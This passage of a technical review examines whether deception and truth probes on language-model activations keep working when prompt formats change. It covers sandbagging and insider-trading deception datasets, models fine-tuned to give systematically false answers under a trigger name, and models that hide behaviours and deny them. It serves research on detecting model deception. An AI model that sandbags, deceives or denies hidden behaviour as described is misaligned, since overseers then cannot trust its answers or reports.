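| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model, without such labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the other insider-trading dataset, which left little room for improvement. Probes trained directly on the new datasets, using the same 100 components, scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Restricting the probe to a few components therefore nearly restored transfer on the two harder datasets.

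Subsets of the highest-variance components matched the best subset of the same size only on the easy dataset. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily did about as well as the full activations, so the probe seems to have relied most on features that don't transfer.

Still, Yoo and Skapars had to use labelled examples from the new dataset to choose the subsets, and they describe the result as an upper bound. They tested each subset on a held-out fifth of the data, which guards against fitting individual examples but not against using a surface feature, such as response length, that happens to correlate with deception in both datasets. A component for that feature would raise the held-out score too. The experiment shows that the roleplaying data contain information that carries over to the new datasets, but that information need not be a representation of deception.

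The selection without labels is more informative about what transfers. A language model read the roleplaying examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating any component received, in both of two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging.

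The results come from one model, one layer and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not check whether removing the chosen components changes the model's behaviour. The datasets differ in scenario as well as layout. The method may have fewer differences to overcome when only the format changes, but no one seems to have tested this.

### Deception probes that rank examples backwards

In informal experiments posted online in 2026, an independent researcher trained deception probes on roleplaying responses, which are free-form dialogues, and tested them on sandbagging responses, which are answers to multiple-choice questions. In five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.16 and 0.27, so the probes usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Reversing the sign of the probes' scores would give AUROCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but choosing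 the sign requires labelled sandbagging examples.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score was 0.16, whereas the ordinary probe that Yoo and Skapars trained on the same model scored 0.61. The online experiments used activations from a little over a quarter of the way through the network, while Yoo and Skapars used activations from about halfway. The choice of layer may matter, because the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues also ranked negated sentences backwards, but only in early layers. The two studies also prepared their activations differently, so the layer may not fully explain the gap.

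The researcher tested whether the layout caused the reversal by replacing each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this raised the AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 for a separately trained probe that averaged over the last four tokens.

The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that the "deceptive" label was based on, so the rewriting changed more than the format. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's deception rather than producing their own. A score based only on which collection a question came from had an AUROC of 0.95 on the sandbagging labels, so a probe could rank these examples well, or in reverse order, just by detecting the question's source.

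## Does the probe's reading change when the model's own answer changes?

A probe can also fail in a new format because the model now judges some statements differently. Retraining the probe and comparing directions detect this poorly because both score the probe against the facts rather than the model's judgments. A third test compares the probe's reading with the model's answer on each statement. If the probe tracks the model's judgments, its reading should change on the same statements where the model's answer changes.

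Averages can't show whether a probe's reading changes when the model's own answer changes. Haller and colleagues found that their probes and P(True), a reading of the model's own answers, both did worse on average as text became less familiar, but different statements could account for each decline.

### Counting the changes

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher presents 1,000 statements to a model in formats A and B. For each statement, the researcher records whether the model's answer ("true" or "false") changes between formats and whether the probe's reading changes.

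| | Probe's reading changes | Probe's reading stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer changes | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Model's answer stays | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

If the two kinds of change were unrelated, we would expect 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 50 statements to show both. The researcher finds 150. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes/no variables, is

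φ = (150 × 700 − 50 × 100) / √(200 × 800 × 250 × 750) ≈ 0.58.

With these totals φ can't exceed 0.87, since 50 of the probe's changes have no changed answer to go with them.

The probe's reading changed on 75% of the statements where the model's answer changed, and on 12.5% of the others. This supports the idea that much of the probe's apparent failure comes from the model changing its judgment. The 100 statements where only the probe's reading changed are better candidates for a shortcut learned by the probe or a rotation in the model's representation.

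The researcher should also check the direction of each change. Suppose the probe read "true" and the model answered "false" in format A, and both reversed in format B. The statement counts among the 150 even though the probe and the model disagreed in both formats.

### Borderline statements

The same table could also arise if the probe's reading and the model's answer change on the same statements for unrelated reasons. A statement close to the threshold needs only a small shift to cross it, and a statement that is borderline for the model may well be borderline for the probe.

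Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 statements are borderline for both the model and the probe. Among these, the model's answer changes on 200 and the probe's reading changes on 225, independently of each other. By chance, we would then expect both to change on 300 × (200/300) × (225/300) = 150 statements. If the probe's other 25 changes fall among the 700 clear statements, every number in the table is the same as before, and φ is still 0.58.

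This explanation works only if the rates of change are high. Random jitter moves a borderline statement across the threshold at most about half of the time. If the probe's rate never exceeded one half in any group, the probe and the model would both change on at most 100 statements by chance, half of the 200 on which the model's answer changed. For the overlap to reach 150, the format would have to push borderline statements systematically in one direction. It could do this by adding an offset to the probe's scores and separately making the model more likely to answer "true".

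To control for borderline statements, the researcher compares statements with equal margins. The model's margin is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", and the probe's margin is its distance from the threshold. The researcher groups the statements by both margins in format A, calculates how many in each group would change both answer and reading if the two changed independently, and adds these numbers up. In the example with 300 borderline statements, the sum is 150, which equals the observed number. If the model's answer had changed on 120 of the borderline statements and 80 of the clear ones, and the probe's reading on 150 and 100, the expected number would be 60 + 11 = 71. The other 79 statements on which both changed would be evidence that the probe and the answer respond to the same thing in the new format.

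Wide groups only partly solve the problem, because statements within a group still differ in how close they are to the threshold. The control can also be too strict. A probe whose margins match the model's margins in format A probably reads something about the model's confidence, even if that doesn't explain what happened in format B.

No published study seems to have counted how often a probe's reading changes along with the model's answer when the prompt format changes. The nearest evidence comes from a single format. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes on the last layer of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the models' own answers to true-or-false questions. For GPT-J, the probe was right on 88.6% of science exam questions and the model on 84.1%, while a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The gain from averaging suggests that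 the probe and the answer partly draw on different information.

Most disagreements occurred where either the probe or the model was uncertain, so the margin control matters. Cases where they confidently disagreed and the probe was right were common only on CREAK, a set of factual claims. GPT-J's own accuracy there was 50.4%, about what guessing would give, so the prompt may have failed to get an answer out of the model. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and expected better prompts to change the pattern, especially on CREAK.

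### Why disagreement doesn't convict the probe

If the model's answer changes and the probe's reading doesn't, the probe may still be right, because a model can encode an answer that it doesn't give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contained both the correct answer and the model's choice, even on questions where the two differed.

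A probe can often recover the right value even when the model's answer is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to return the right value from among competing ones. On trials where it returned a wrong one, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

The answer format also affects the model's own answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested knowledge of mythology in 18 open models. Probes choosing among ten classes averaged 0.79 accuracy, while the models averaged 0.67 when they picked from a list and 0.26 when they answered freely. The paper attributes the models' drop to suppression of knowledge during generation, not to the task format. But the list supplies candidate answers, which makes the question easier, and giving the model a list closes 41 of the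 53 percentage points between the probes and the free answers. A researcher who compared the probe only with free answers would find disagreement on many items and learn little about the probe.

The item-by-item test would be more informative with two probes like those in the multiple-choice study, one for the model's choice and one for the correct answer. If only the choice probe's reading changes along with the model's answers in format B, the format has probably changed the model's output but not its judgment. If the correct-answer probe's reading also changes on the same statements, it is more likely that the model's judgment has changed.

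The two probes must be trained on data in which the correct answer and the model's choice differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that when a model answers truthfully throughout the training data, the two labels are identical, so a probe could have learned either. It found that such probes followed the correct answer in the middle layers and the model's answer only in later ones. Whether a probe appears to follow the model's answer can therefore depend on the layer.

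Claims that a model has hidden knowledge need their own controls. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write free answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the activations. It also includes a task in which the model judges whether an ant moving around a grid ends at a proposed position. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the proposed position alone predicts correctness only at chance (0.500). On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's answer margin scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to track, they scored 0.58 and 0.54, so there was almost no hidden knowledge to find.

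*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) likewise reports that probes beat the model's output in only one setting, TruthfulQA, where models confidently repeat common misconceptions. Probes reached 0.80 to 0.94 there, while output-based scores reached 0.44 to 0.64. A probe trained on TruthfulQA labels could also do well by recognising what misconceptions sound like, so this advantage doesn't prove that the model encodes the correct answers as correct.

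### Models trained to answer falsely

Researchers rarely know whether an ordinary model's changed answer reflects a changed judgment. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models for which this is much clearer. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular systematic error when an otherwise identical prompt contained "Bob".

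The errors follow rules. In the addition task, the model sees an addition problem with a proposed result, and in Bob's contexts it has learned to accept the result if it equals the correct answer with the first digit increased by one. In the capitals task, it accepts a city if that city is the most populous in its region. Mallen and colleagues created 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each, producing 96 models.

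They trained probes on Alice's prompts only and applied them unchanged to Bob's. They measured the results by the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts. Both probes are trained on the last layer. In Bob's contexts, a probe that follows the truth scores about 1, and one that follows the model's false answers scores about 0.

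The best method appends each of the two possible answers to the prompt in turn and trains a logistic regression on the resulting pair of activations. It recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. A probe retrained on correct labels in Bob's contexts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's, so the false answers had hardly weakened the encoding of the correct ones.

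In an item-by-item comparison on such a model, the answers would change on every question where Alice's and Bob's rules differ, while a good probe's reading would stay the same. Because the ground truth is known, we can tell that the probe is right and only the output has changed. Someone who didn't know how the models were made might blame the probe for not matching the model's answers.

Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, whereas those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which the probe's AUROC, on the kind of data it was trained on, exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin.

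Probes trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts also kept predicting those labels in Alice's contexts, even when the model gave a different answer, so the carry-over was not specific to truth. The models seem to compute both answers in both contexts and then select one. Fine-tuning may have encouraged this, because it rewarded both rules. A model without such training may not compute the correct answer under an unfamiliar format, so probes probably did better here than they would on such a model.

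Mallen and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B with different prompt templates. The table gives the recovered share of the gap on the easy-to-hard test with a single template, with ten or more templates assigned at random, and with varied templates that all end in the question "Is the statement factually correct?"

| Probing method | Single template | Varied templates | Varied, same final question |
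|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression on answer pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS (no labels) | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Average of all nine methods | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Mallen and colleagues conclude that varied templates make the model's knowledge harder to extract linearly. The average across methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41, but most of the drop came from methods trained without labels, such as CCS, which searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite readings. The probes trained with labels lost little or nothing, except one that fell from 0.87 to 0.71. Each example received a random template, so these probes were trained and tested on the same templates. The result therefore supports training on pooled templates but doesn't show how a probe would do on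 a template missing from its training data.

*MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as one of three benchmarks for extracting hidden knowledge. *Did you lie?* (2026) fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models into 13 variants with hidden behaviours, such as dodging requests for meat recipes. These variants reason about the behaviour in their written chain of thought but deny it in their answers, so readers can check what the model has worked out without relying on a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing personas that contradict the facts. It reports that a probe trained on plain statements can perform poorly in chat settings, so it adds a version trained with chat templates. When the probe trained on plain statements is tested on these personas, the persona and the format change together, so a failure could come from either.

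### Emphasis in read-aloud sentences

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares a probe with the same model's answers about word emphasis rather than truth. It uses audiobook recordings in which software labelled each word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent. A text model has to predict each word's label from the sentence alone.

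For Qwen3.8 27B, they compared the following ways of getting at the label.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0 |
| Linear probe on the embedding layer (word without context) | 62.9 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7 |
| Model prompted, no examples | 58.6 |
| Model prompted, 500 examples | 62.0 |

The probe outperforms the prompted model by 4.7 points, but it could have gained this simply by learning where the labelling software draws the line between levels. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fitted a correction to the model's label probabilities, which raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. They also compared different occurrences of the same word, so that knowing the word would not help. The probe separated prominent from non-prominent occurrences with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the model's answer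 with 500 examples and 0.52 for the embedding-layer probe. The model's answer therefore contains some, but not all, of the contextual information in the activations.

For prompted models, the format of the answer mattered more than the wording of the instructions. Asking Qwen which words "would be read longest and loudest" instead of which are prominent changed accuracy by half a point or less. In the item-by-item test, many changed answers may therefore come from how the model has to write its answer rather than how it reads the content. But format errors can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen chose among the permitted labels word by word and no answer needed parsing.

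One weakness of the comparison as evidence about hidden knowledge is that the labels come from one reader's voice, and two readers of the same text agree on only 63.8% of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the model most likely gives a plausible reading of the sentence instead of the one in the recording. If so, the prompt and the probe test slightly different things. The probe also used activations from the sentence, whereas the prompted model received the sentence inside a set of instructions. An item-by-item test should take the probe's reading and the model's answer from the same prompt.

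### How far equivalent prompts drift apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the source of changed answers in the activations themselves. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 equivalent templates and ran them through 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Let Δ*h* be the difference between the activations of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and *g* the gradient, which measures how fast the log-probability of a given answer changes as the activation moves. To a first approximation, the change in log-probability is

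Δ log *P* ≈ *g* · Δ*h*, and so |Δ log *P*| ≤ |*g*| |Δ*h*|.

In Llama-3.2-3B, |Δ*h*| grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not fast enough to keep the upper bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them, and that this is why the models' answers vary. Extra spaces, changed case and stray punctuation generally moved the activations more than synonyms did, and typos moved them most.

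The drift is real, but it is weaker evidence about answers than Liu and Chu suggest. The product |*g*| |Δ*h*| is the maximum change, reached only if Δ*h* points along the gradient. In this model's 3,072-dimensional space, a random difference typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the gradient, so it would produce about 2% of the maximum. Activation norms also tend to grow with depth, so the distance between two prompts can grow even if the angle between them stays the same. Liu and Chu normalised the activations of the image network that they use as an example of clustering, but measured raw distances in the language models. Showing that a model disperses equivalent prompts would also require comparing their distances with those between prompts that differ in meaning.

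Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's activation at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49, roughly a twelvefold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. They take this as confirmation that distance drives sensitivity. But the replacement makes the rest of the computation more similar almost by construction, and more so the later it happens. The experiment shows that by the middle layers the replaced activation already contains much of what determines the answer, but not which part of the difference matters.

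For probes, the useful question is how much of Δ*h* is the same for every statement. Liu and Chu found that in most of their models the template explained more of the variation in the raw score of the next token than the question did. A template effect of this kind is an offset. One can split a probe's score for statement *i* in format *t* in the same way:

*s* = *a* + *b*ᵢ + *c*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ,

where *a* is the overall average, *b*ᵢ depends only on the statement, *c*ₜ only on the format, and *e*ᵢₜ is what remains. Since *c*ₜ is an offset, a fall in AUROC has to come from *e*ᵢₜ. Applying the same split to the model's margin gives a second set of remainders. If the two sets correlate across statements, the probe's reading and the model's answer respond to the format in the same way. This version of the item-by-item test doesn't depend on thresholds, although if a format shrinks all margins towards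 zero, it will still produce some correlation, so the control for equal margins remains necessary.

### Testing a direction by intervention

All of this evidence is correlational. To learn whether the model uses a direction found in format A when it processes format B, a researcher has to steer or patch the activations and check whether the model's answer changes.

If adding a truth direction from format A makes the model more likely to answer "true" in format B, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to, later layers respond to that direction in both formats. A direction that captured only a shortcut would be unlikely to have these effects. A large added vector can also influence the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, so it's worth testing what happens when the direction is removed. If the answers in format B get worse without it, the model was relying on it.

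A failure to flip the model's answers is harder to interpret. Suppose false statements have a margin of −2 in both formats, and adding the vector raises it by 3 in format A but only by 1 in format B. The answers flip only in format A, so a researcher who counts flips might conclude that the model ignores the direction in format B. But at three times the strength, the answers would flip there too if the effect grows in proportion. The researcher should therefore measure changes in the margin and test several strengths, as well as several layers, since the truth signal can emerge later in one format than in another.

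Mallen and colleagues found that directions computed from the difference between class averages affected the model's output far more than those from logistic regression, so a failed intervention with a logistic probe's weights is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. A reversed effect is more informative than no effect, because neither the intervention's strength nor a poor choice of layer easily explains a change of sign. For example, a steering vector pushed towards "no" after Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras. Patching between formats can also work when the whole vectors are nearly orthogonal, as with the head outputs that Opiełka and colleagues copied from multiple-choice into open-ended prompts.

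Any large enough change to the activations will alter some answers, so a direction's effect has to exceed that of random directions of the same length. But ordinary random directions are a weak control, because they lie mostly along dimensions where activations hardly vary. Noël's directions with randomly flipped signs are a fairer control because they come from real activations.

Comparisons of the components that a model uses in two formats also need a measure of how much those components overlap when the format stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the connections inside models that matter most when they rate a text, then reworded the rating instruction and traced them again. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between the two sets of 200 connections was 74.9% of their union, so about 171 were the same. Random sets overlapped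 by less than 5%. Sets traced on two halves of the data with the original wording overlapped by only 65% to 70%. Rewording therefore changed the connections no more than resampling the examples did, so the 25% of the union that the two sets didn't share is not evidence of an effect of the wording.

Interventions and the item-by-item count can be combined. In the invented example, let *s*_A and *s*_B be the probe's scores for a statement in the two formats. Adding

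(*s*_A − *s*_B) *w* / |*w*|²

to the activation in format B restores the score from format A and changes nothing perpendicular to the probe's direction. If this brings back the model's original answer on many of the 150 statements where both changed, and random changes of equal length don't, the shift along *w* helped to change the answers. If it has no effect at any reasonable layer, the probe and the answer may have changed together only because the statements were borderline.
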